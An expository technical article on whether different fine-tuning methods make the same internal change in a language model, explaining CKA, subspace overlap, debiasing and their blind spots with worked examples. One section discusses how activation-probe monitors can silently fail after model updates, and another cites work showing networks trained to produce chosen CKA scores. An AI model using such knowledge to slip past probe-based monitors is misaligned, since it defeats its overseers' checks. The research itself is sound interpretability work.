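# Do different fine-tuning methods make the same internal change? Comparing models with centred kernel alignment and subspace overlap

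## What it means for two fine-tuned models to share an internal edit

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model (the base model), which has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers adjust the base model's weights until it follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or refuses dangerous requests. Fine-tuning runs can differ in their data, loss function (the quantity that training reduces), optimiser, random seed and which parameters training can change. A training route is one complete set of these choices.

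Two fine-tuning methods often produce models with about the same benchmark score, but they may not have made the same change inside the model. Accuracy cannot show whether they did, because very different computations can produce the same answer. Yet Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, observe that researchers compare the growing list of losses for teaching reasoning almost exclusively by accuracy.

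### Layers, activations and the two ways to measure an edit

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose several heads work in parallel to move information between token positions, and an MLP part, a small network that works on each position separately. Each part takes a linear projection of the vector, computes a result from it, and adds that result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

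To compare two models, a researcher feeds both the same prompts and records the residual stream at the same layer and token position, often the last token. The recorded vectors form an activation matrix $H$ for each model, with one row per prompt and one column per dimension. Subtracting the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned model's gives the activation difference, $\Delta H = H_{\text{ft}} - H_{\text{base}}$. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds its vectors from this kind of subtraction, with identical prompts and matching layers.

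The other option is to subtract weights. The weight update $\Delta W$ is the fine-tuned weight matrix minus the base one, computed separately for every matrix in the model. It requires no prompts, but unlike $\Delta H$, it doesn't show which parts of the update matter on real text. $\Delta H$ depends on the choice of prompts. It also accumulates across layers, so an edit in layer 3 shows up in the activations of layer 30.

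Both objects are large matrices, so the next step is to find the few directions that account for most of the change. Singular value decomposition (SVD) does this. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and the test only three prompts:

| Prompt | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 6? | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | (3, 4) |
| What is 48 × 35? | (0, 2) | (6, 10) | (6, 8) |
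| Tell me about Lisbon. | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The two arithmetic prompts moved the same way, along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the first by 5 units and the second by 10. The Lisbon prompt moved by 1 unit at a right angle to that. SVD recovers this description from the numbers alone. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$\Delta H = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

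where each $v$ is a direction in the residual stream, each $u$ lists how strongly each prompt moved along it, and each singular value $\sigma$ gives the strength of the piece. All the $v$'s are perpendicular to one another, as are all the $u$'s, and the strongest piece comes first. Here $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{125} \approx 11.2$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$, so the first piece holds 125/126 of the squared size of the change. A researcher who keeps the $k$ strongest directions has the principal subspace. With $k = 1$ in this example, it is the line through (0.6, 0.8).

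The same decomposition works on $\Delta W$, but $u$ and $v$ have different meanings here. A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, so the right singular vectors $v$ are the input directions the update responds to, and the left singular vectors $u$ are the output directions it writes to. Only some matrices write directly to the residual stream. The output of a query matrix, for example, stays inside its attention head.

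### The training routes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token in a set of example answers. These answers stay fixed throughout training, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes in its definition. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model generates several answers per prompt, a checker discards the wrong ones, and SFT runs on the rest.

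Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group average more likely and the others less likely. In online GRPO, the model being trained generates these answers, so the training data change as the model changes. Offline GRPO weights answers from a stored set in a similar way.

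Several of these losses are similar in form. In the versions that Nikolich and colleagues compare, SFT, rejection sampling and offline GRPO all multiply the negative log-probability of each answer by a weight, and only the weights differ. For a prompt with four stored answers, one of which is right, SFT gives all four a weight of 1. Rejection sampling gives the right answer a weight of 1 and the others 0. Offline GRPO uses the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, plus 0.1, which is 0.85 for the right answer and −0.15 for each wrong one.

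Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a different form. It trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and its loss falls as the model widens the gap between them relative to a frozen reference model:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g_w - g_l)}\right)$$

Here $g_w$ is the log-probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, minus the log-probability that the reference model gives to it. $g_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the gap between the two. Only the gap matters, so the probability of the preferred answer can drop as long as that of the rejected answer drops further.

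Fine-tuning methods also differ in which weight changes they allow. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product gives the update $\Delta W = BA$, up to a fixed scale. Nikolich and colleagues used LoRA of rank 32 on the four attention matrices in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each of those 144 updates therefore has at most 32 non-zero singular values, and the MLP weights do not change. Some of the difference between a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one may come from these restrictions.

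Training a steering vector is narrower still, because it freezes every weight and adjusts only a vector added to the residual stream. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) applies this method to mathematical reasoning. Since $\Delta W$ is zero everywhere, researchers can compare this method with the others only through $\Delta H$.

### Four things "the same change" can mean

Models A and B might start from the same base model, with A fine-tuned using SFT and B using DPO, and both end up declining to state doses for prescription drugs.

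The weakest claim is that A and B show the same behaviour, meaning that on every test prompt both decline or both answer. They could still differ internally. A might represent all dosage questions in one tight cluster and decline any prompt that falls within it. B might represent "how much warfarin should I take" right beside "what is warfarin for", and decline through many small exceptions. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes that similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations, and that agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy.

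A stronger claim is that the two models have the same relations between prompts. Suppose A and B both form the single cluster, equally tight and equally far from everything else. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) tests for this by comparing the two models' tables of inner products between prompts. But A may form its cluster by shifting dosage questions along a direction $p$, while B shifts them along a perpendicular direction $q$. If the base model's activations have no component along either direction, and both models shift prompt $i$ by the same amount $a_i$, then the inner product between prompts $i$ and $j$ grows by $a_i a_j in both models. The two tables are then identical even though the edits share no direction. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) makes the same distinction in a model of two languages with a shared hidden structure, where similar geometry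 appears without shared directions.

A third claim is that both fine-tuning methods edited the same directions, which subspace overlap measures. A shared direction can still have different effects in the two models. Suppose A and B both push along $p$. In A, later layers use $p$ to produce a refusal. In B, the push along $p$ is a by-product, and the refusal comes from a late attention head that responds to units such as "mg". If the $p$ component is removed from the activations while each model is answering, A starts to state doses and B still declines. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a real case of a direction with unequal effects. A vector computed from a base model's activations makes its reasoning-trained descendant backtrack, that is, abandon a line of thought and return to an earlier point, but does not make the base model backtrack.

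The last claim is that the two models share a causal mechanism, meaning that the same internal parts produce the behaviour in both. Researchers can establish this only by intervening, which can mean deleting a component, swapping it between models, or adding a vector, and then watching the output. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tests for sameness at this level and finds that models trained with GRPO, SFT and DPO mostly use the same attention heads for a task.

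These claims do not form a hierarchy in which each one implies those below it. Two models can rely on the same attention heads and still write different directions through them. An edit along exactly the right direction, but at a tenth of the strength, may not change behaviour.

### Why copies of one base model share coordinates

Two models can edit the same direction only if a direction means the same thing in both, which is generally not true of separately trained networks. Transformer layers read from and write to the residual stream through learned matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get the same function with different numbers. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied every matrix that touches the stream of a modified transformer by a random rotation or its transpose, and the loss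 changed by less than it does between random seeds. Because the same behaviour is possible in many coordinate systems, two networks with different random starting weights are unlikely to settle on the same one. Weights can also differ without changing the function, which is why *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) warns against relying on raw parameters when merging networks.

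Two copies of one base model start with identical weights, and fine-tuning usually doesn't move them far, so their updates share a coordinate system and can be meaningfully subtracted. For LoRA, the comparison should use the product $BA$, because many different pairs of $B$ and $A$ give the same product.

*Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) provides some evidence that shared starting weights make models compatible, using small models that send one another vectors as messages. One pair with the same starting weights but a different order of training data could exchange messages without translation. All 26 sender-to-receiver combinations across different starting weights failed, even with a fitted translation. Another pair with the same starting weights was only partly compatible, so a shared start helps but does not guarantee compatibility.

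The rule for separate networks is also only approximate. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that separately trained models match slightly better on their native axes than after a random rotation (0.27 against 0.25). Elhage and colleagues had already found that certain coordinates carry unusually large values, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately. The effect is too small to make directions transferable between unrelated models, so researchers fit a map from one activation space to the other, as in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) and *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025).

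### What depends on the answer

Whether two fine-tuned models share an internal edit matters in practice because it affects whether a probe can be reused across them. A probe is a linear classifier that computes $w \cdot x + b$ from an activation vector $x$ and flags the prompt if the score is high. Developers can use one to monitor for harmful requests or leaks of personal data, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that such monitors often stay fixed while the model changes. If a new fine-tuning method moves the direction that $w$ picks out, the monitor can fail without any visible sign in the model's answers.

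Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes get worse when a model is updated. Duan trained probes for four monitoring tasks on two models, froze the probes, updated the models and tested the probes again. The test measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when LoRA ran on a model compressed to 4 bits. Compression without training caused such a drop in about 2% of cases. Probes retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the performance, so the information had usually survived but its direction had moved.

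*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. In four model families, distillation and instruction tuning rotated the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC of the base model's probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. This may be partly because a probe's score changes only with movement along $w$, not perpendicular to it. The task probably matters too, since Duan's most stable monitor also used XSTest and had a large drop in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the privacy monitor. Tsatsos also chose layers where the two classes separated well, while Duan tested six fixed depths.

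Both studies train a probe on one model and apply it to a descendant of that model. Applying a probe trained on A to B is a harder test, because two edits separate the models instead of one. The same problem arises when transferring corrections. When *Small Vectors, Big Effects* moved trained steering vectors from instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned relatives into base models, the vectors produced 28% to 74% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors produced.

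## Computing CKA between two fine-tuned models

CKA compares two models by the relations between prompts, so the first step is to choose the prompts. Models A and B and their base must all receive the same tokens. If each model generated its own answer, the activations would differ partly because the texts differ. To study activations in the middle of an answer, a researcher can give all three models the same fixed answer.

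A CKA score applies only to the prompts used to compute it. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image datasets and found that many pairs' scores differed across datasets. Scores varied most for pairs with middling averages and least for those with very high or very low averages. Someone comparing two training methods for mathematical reasoning should therefore probably compute CKA separately on mathematics problems and ordinary text, and report both scores.

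Recording several token positions per prompt, instead of only the last, adds rows with little extra compute. But tokens from the same prompt share a context, so 50 tokens from each of 200 prompts give less independent information than the last tokens of 10,000 separate prompts.

### The calculation at one layer

Let $n$ be the number of prompts and $p$ the number of dimensions in the residual stream. At each layer, the researcher does the following:

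1. Record an $n \times p$ activation matrix from each model.
2. Centre each matrix by subtracting from every column its mean over the prompts. This gives $X$ for model A and $Y$ for model B.
3. Form the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product between the centred activations of prompts $i$ and $j$.
4. Take the cosine between the two tables, treating each one as a long list of $n^2$ numbers.

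$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The same number comes out of a formula that never builds the Gram matrices:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The two forms agree because both numerators equal the trace of $XX^\top YY^\top$. The choice between them depends on memory. With 10,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries and $X^\top Y$ has about 17 million.

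This is linear CKA. Other versions replace the inner product with another kernel (a function that scores the similarity of two vectors), such as the RBF kernel, whose value falls as the vectors get farther apart. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most of its experiments, and most later work uses the linear one.

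Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA to compare networks trained from different random starting weights, which is a different problem from the one here. Such networks have no common coordinates. Earlier work had mostly used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose activations correlate as strongly as possible. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the activations does not change the CCA score. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are examples.

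"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tests similarity measures by whether they can match corresponding layers across networks. The test used ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, trained from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, each measure was used to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for any version of CCA. The gap was much smaller on transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

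When two models are fine-tuned from the same base model, layer 12 of A corresponds to layer 12 of B and the two share coordinates, so this problem doesn't arise. The harder task is to detect a small difference between activations that are mostly the same, and the layer-matching test provides little evidence of how well CKA does this.

### Why two copies of one base score close to 1

In a small example, the residual stream has two dimensions and there are four prompts. The base model separates mathematics prompts from travel prompts on the first axis and does not use the second. Route A adds a signal on the second axis that marks whether a prompt is in English or French, while Route B uses that axis to mark whether the prompt is short or long.

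| Prompt | Base | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short maths question in English | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Long maths question in French | (3, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Long travel question in English | (−3, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Short travel question in French | (−3, 0) | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

Every column already has a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing. The first row of A's Gram matrix is 10, 8, −8, −10, and the first row of B's is 10, 8, −10, −8. Multiplying matching entries and adding them gives 324 for this row and 1,296 for the whole table, since the other three rows contain the same numbers in a different order. The squared entries of either table add up to 1,312. The score is therefore

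$$\text{CKA}(A, B) = \frac{1296}{1312} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 0.99$$

But language and length are uncorrelated across these prompts. Subtracting the base model's activations leaves (1, −1, 1, −1) as A's second column and (1, −1, −1, 1) as B's. Their inner product is zero, so CKA between the two activation differences is 0.

Kornblith and colleagues give another form of the formula that explains the gap. Using the singular value decomposition from the previous section, let $u_i$ be the patterns across prompts in A's centred activations and $\lambda_i$ their squared singular values, with $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ the same for B. Then

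$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, (u_i \cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

The formula weights each match between patterns by the product of their squared singular values. In the example, the maths-versus-travel pattern has a squared singular value of 36 in both models, so it contributes 36 × 36 = 1,296 to the numerator. The edits have squared singular values of 4, so they would have added only 4 × 4 = 16 even if they had been identical.

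The effect grows quickly as edits get smaller. If the base's variation is $m$ times the size of the edit, two unrelated edits of this kind give a CKA of $m^4/(m^4+1)$, which is 0.5 at $m=1$, 0.94 at $m=2$, and 0.9999 at $m=10$. Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a little, so a CKA of 0.99 between two fine-tuned copies is weak evidence that they share an edit.

CKA also depends on which axis an edit changes. Suppose A and B instead added the same two signals to the first axis, where the base already varies. A's values there would be 4, 2, −2, −4 and B's would be 4, 2, −4, −2, and CKA would fall to 0.81. The edits are as large and as unrelated as before, but they now change the largest pattern instead of adding variation on a separate axis. The edits to a layer that scores 0.81 may therefore be no more divergent than the edits to a layer that scores 0.99.

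### Subtracting the base or adding it as a third point

The simplest remedy is to centre the two activation differences $\Delta H$ and compute CKA on them instead. In the example this gives 0 whichever axis the edits use, and it would give 1 if both routes had added the same signal.

This option also has weaknesses. CKA ignores overall scale, so the score doesn't show whether an edit is large or negligible, and the size of $\Delta H$ relative to $H$ should be reported with it. A large but uninteresting part of the edit can also dominate $\Delta H$, just as the base dominates $H$. For example, if both routes did little more than stretch the base's activations by 2%, the two differences would be almost identical and the score would be close to 1. Computing CKA between $\Delta H$ and the base's activations would reveal this.

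As with whole activations, the CKA score on $\Delta H$ does not show whether the two edits share a direction. In the first version of the example, both edits lie on the second axis, so their subspace overlap is 1, but CKA on $\Delta H$ is 0.

The other remedy keeps the whole activations and adds the base as a third model. This gives three scores: $c_{AB}$ between the fine-tuned models, and $c_{0A}$ and $c_{0B}$ between the base and each of them. Since each score is a cosine, they can go into the standard formula for a partial correlation, which measures how far two things agree beyond what both share with a third:

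$$r = \frac{c_{AB} - c_{0A}\,c_{0B}}{\sqrt{(1 - c_{0A}^2)(1 - c_{0B}^2)}}$$

When the edits are on the second axis, each fine-tuned model scores $\sqrt{81/82} \approx 0.994$ against the base. The product of the two scores is 81/82, so $r = 0$. When the edits are on the first axis, each model scores 0.9 against the base, the product is 0.81, and $r$ is again 0. Two identical edits would give $r = 1$ in either case.

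Checking only whether A is closer to B than to the base is cruder. In the first version of the example, A is closer to B only when the correlation between the two edit patterns exceeds about 0.7, so this check would miss a moderately shared edit.

The partial correlation is sensitive to small errors because it divides one small difference by another. In the example, an error of 0.001 in $c_{AB}$ moves $r$ by 0.08. Computing CKA on $\Delta H$ avoids this, but the number of prompts then matters more.

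### How many prompts a score needs

The usual formula gives scores that are too high when prompts are few relative to dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the score that two matrices of unrelated random numbers receive. When both have $p$ dimensions, it simplifies to

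$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, pure noise scores about 0.98 on 100 prompts, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.29 on 10,000.

The bias comes mainly from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each prompt is compared with itself. Those entries are squared lengths, so they are positive in both models' matrices even if the models have nothing in common. With few prompts and many dimensions, they outweigh the off-diagonal entries.

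Unrelated real activations score lower than random numbers because most of their variance lies in a few directions. The participation ratio, $\gamma = (\sum \lambda_i)^2 / \sum \lambda_i^2$, is a common estimate of how many directions matter. It equals $p$ when the variance is spread evenly and 1 when it all lies in one direction. In the formula above, $\gamma$ roughly replaces $p$. If $\gamma$ is 50, unrelated activations would score about 0.05 on 1,000 prompts instead of 0.80.

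The bias makes little difference for the full activations $H$ of two fine-tuned copies, because the true score is close to 1. It matters much more for $\Delta H$, where the true score may be close to 0. The bias may also be larger for $\Delta H$ than for $H$, because subtracting the base activations can remove the few directions that held most of the variance and leave the rest spread over more dimensions.

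A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the Gram matrices before centring, with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of $n$ ones. An estimator by Song and colleagues, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) set out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, replaces the sum of products in the numerator with

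$$S(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}\right]$$

The last two terms do the work of centring without bringing the diagonal back in. Debiased CKA is then $S(K,L)/\sqrt{S(K,K)\,S(L,L)}$.

Unlike the standard form, this version can be negative. It gives −0.5 for the activation differences on the example's four prompts. Two unrelated patterns over four prompts have a squared correlation of about one third on average, so a squared correlation of exactly zero is less agreement than expected by chance. With thousands of prompts, the correction becomes small if $\gamma$ is also small.

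Murphy and colleagues tested standard and debiased CKA on data with no true similarity. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared image classifiers with human brain recordings and shuffled the recordings so that the rows no longer referred to the same images. For magnetoencephalography recordings, standard CKA was as high after shuffling as before. Debiased CKA was near zero on all the shuffled data but slightly positive for unshuffled functional MRI, so removing the bias did not remove the real signal.

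Even then, dividing by a square root of estimates reintroduces a little bias, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator. Chun and colleagues found a further downward bias when researchers record only a sample of a network's units. By their approximation, two identical representations with a participation ratio of 100 would score about 0.67 instead of 1 if researchers sampled 200 units separately from each. Brain recordings inevitably have this problem, but researchers studying a language model can avoid it by keeping every dimension of the residual stream.

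Xiong and colleagues study an alternative whose square does have an unbiased estimator. Their centred kernel distance (CKD) is the size of the difference between the two centred Gram matrices, whereas CKA is the cosine between them. CKD is useful for comparing models fine-tuned from the same base. When the edits lie in directions that the base doesn't use, as on the second axis of the example, the base contributes the same amount to both matrices and cancels out. However, CKD has no fixed upper limit, so a value is hard to interpret without comparing it with the size of the edits.

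Ciernik and colleagues found that a varied subset of 10,000 images was enough to give accurate linear CKA scores for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. That figure is for whole activations of separately trained vision models and may not carry over to $\Delta H$ in a language model. It is safer to compute the score on 500 prompts, then 1,000, then 2,000, and so on until it stops changing. The bound Xiong and colleagues derive for CKD is encouraging because the error shrinks with the number of inputs and recorded units at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are.

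For error bars, Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the data. They warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable when CKD is close to zero, as CKD often will be for the whole activations of two fine-tuned copies. In that case they suggest other methods, such as a permutation test, which compares the score with scores from shuffled data.

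### When one prompt decides the score

More prompts don't protect against outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took an activation matrix, made a copy, and asked what happens to CKA between the two when some rows of the copy move a distance $c$ in one direction. For a single row $x$, their theorem gives this limit as $c$ grows:

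$$\text{CKA} \to \frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x_i \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{\gamma}$$

With 10,000 prompts, a participation ratio of 100 and a moved row of average length, the score falls towards about 0.001 as $c$ grows, even though the other 9,999 rows of the copy are unchanged. This happens because the moved row's Gram entry grows with $c^2$ and eventually outweighs all the other entries in the Gram matrix.

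Davari and colleagues checked this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the activations of 10,000 images at the last layer before the output, and shifted those of one class in a direction that did not cross any class boundary. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to about 0 after a short distance, even though one linear classifier still sorted both sets with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of a single image had the same effect, but only at a much larger distance.

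Networks can also be trained to produce chosen CKA scores while keeping the same outputs. In one experiment, the original classifier had an accuracy of 85.9%. A version trained so that CKA scored all its layers as similar had 85.5%, and a version trained so that CKA scored them all as different had 85.4%. Another version, trained so that the grid of scores between layers formed a picture of a Christmas tree, had 85.5%.

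This last experiment is less of a worry when comparing training routes, because nobody optimises those models for a particular CKA score. Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications, and advise the most caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled. A large shift is also harder to hide in a transformer, because most current models normalise the residual stream before each part uses it. A very large component in an unused direction would therefore shrink all the others for that prompt.

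However, outliers also occur without any manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced high similarity among the late layers of large vision models to a few dominant images. A prompt with enormous activations can raise the CKA score between two fine-tuned models if both inherit those activations from the base model, or lower it if only one fine-tuning method produces them. Removing the few prompts with the largest activations and recomputing CKA is a quick way to check whether outliers are affecting the score.

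The same weakness applies to whole patterns of activity. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) penalised similarity to a reference network to encourage a different solution to the task. They rejected CKA as the similarity measure because a network could score near 0 without finding a new solution, by keeping the old one in one subspace and filling the remaining dimensions with activity unrelated to the task. Similarly, CKA on $\Delta H$ could be low if two routes made the same edit for the task but one of them also changed the model's writing style a great deal.

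### Testing CKA against behaviour

Davari and colleagues showed that CKA can change a lot while behaviour stays the same. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, also looked for cases where CKA changes little while behaviour changes. They argued that a good measure should have both specificity, changing little when models differ in unimportant ways, and sensitivity, changing when the model loses something important.

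The specificity test used BERT, an early transformer language model, pretrained several times with different random seeds. The same layer in two such models should be more similar than distant layers of one model. CKA did well, scoring layer 7 of one model as closer to layer 7 of another than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, failed because changing the seed affected it more than any change of layer.

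To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components (directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them) from the activations of one BERT layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detectable once the dissimilarity was greater than that between two models with different seeds. They also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of sentences from the remaining components. At the last layer, CKA passed the threshold only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). PWCCA passed it at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

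The third measure they tested, orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. It passed the threshold at about 85% of components, when accuracy was 70%. According to Ding and colleagues, the results differ because CKA depends on fourth powers of the singular values and Procrustes only on squares, so the largest directions dominate CKA more. The four-prompt example shows the same effect, with a CKA of 0.99 and an equivalent Procrustes similarity of 36/40, or 0.9.

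Ding and colleagues then built larger tests from many models. For each one they chose the best-performing model or layer as a reference, and checked whether those less similar to it also differed more in accuracy. The results for language models include these rank correlations, where 1 would mean perfect agreement:

| What varied | Accuracy measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
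| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, a test of misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |

CKA ranked first when the models differed in layer, which is close to the task that Kornblith and colleagues designed it for. The third row is the nearest to a comparison of fine-tuned models. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. Their accuracy on the HANS examples ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. CKA had the weakest correlation of the three measures there, and the differences between measures were statistically significant at most layers. This would be expected if the shared base dominates the CKA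 score, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

The ranking may not hold for other models or behaviours. Klabunde and colleagues describe a later benchmark, ReSi, which checked more than 20 similarity measures against differences in models' accuracy and predictions. No measure was consistently the best. Ding and colleagues also used only whole activations in their tests, so their results do not show how well CKA on $\Delta H$ would track behaviour.

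## Changes that CKA does not register: rotations and constant shifts

Some changes to a model's activations have no effect on CKA, however many prompts the researcher uses. One of them is a rotation. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so that $RR^\top = I$. Multiplying the centred activations $X$ by $R$ gives the Gram matrix

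$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

CKA is the cosine between two centred Gram matrices, and these two are identical, so $\text{CKA}(X, XR) = 1$.

A constant shift also has no effect on CKA. Adding a fixed vector $b$ to every prompt's activation shifts each column's mean by the same amount as its entries. Centring subtracts the mean, which removes $b$ and leaves $X$ unchanged.

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, demonstrated that CKA does not register rotations, using real activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. As Han rotated the activations step by step towards a random orientation, their squared distance from the originals reached about 700,000 per prompt, while CKA stayed at 1 to machine precision.

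### Perpendicular edits with a CKA of 1

Perpendicular edits can produce identical Gram matrices, as with the dosage questions in the opening section. Suppose the base model separates medical from legal questions along axis 1. Routes A and B both train it to distinguish questions that ask for personal advice, but A encodes this distinction along axis 2 and B along axis 3.

| Prompt | Base | Model A | Model B |
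|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question, asks for advice | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Medical question, asks for a fact | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Legal question, asks for advice | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Legal question, asks for a fact | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) |

A and B have the same Gram matrix, with first row 2, 0, 0, −2, so the CKA between them is exactly 1. The first row for the base is 1, 1, −1, −1, and the base's CKA with either model is $16/\sqrt{16 \times 32} \approx 0.71$. The two edits are perpendicular and their subspace overlap is 0, although judged by CKA alone, both routes changed the model a great deal and in the same way.

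Neither of the previous section's remedies helps. CKA on the activation differences is also 1, because the two edits have the same pattern across prompts. The partial correlation is $(1 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 1$.

The difference matters for anything that responds to a fixed direction. If a later MLP unit has input weights along axis 2, it responds to the advice mark in A but not in B. A probe trained on A along axis 2 would give all four of B's prompts the same score.

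CKA is exactly 1 here only because the base has no activity on axes 2 and 3. If it did, each entry of the Gram matrix would also contain products of the edit with the base's activity along the edited direction, and these products would usually differ between A and B. Two perpendicular edits in a real model would therefore probably score slightly below 1, as small unrelated edits also do.

A trained steering vector is the simplest constant shift. At the layer where the model adds it, CKA between the steered model and the base model is exactly 1. If one method learned the vector $b$ and another learned $-b$, CKA between those two models would also be 1. CKA on $\Delta H$ is undefined, because centring turns every entry into zero. Later layers are nonlinear and respond differently to the shift on different prompts, so part of its effect can appear in their CKA scores. CKA may also miss much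 of what LoRA changes, since there is evidence that LoRA's edits are largely constant across inputs.

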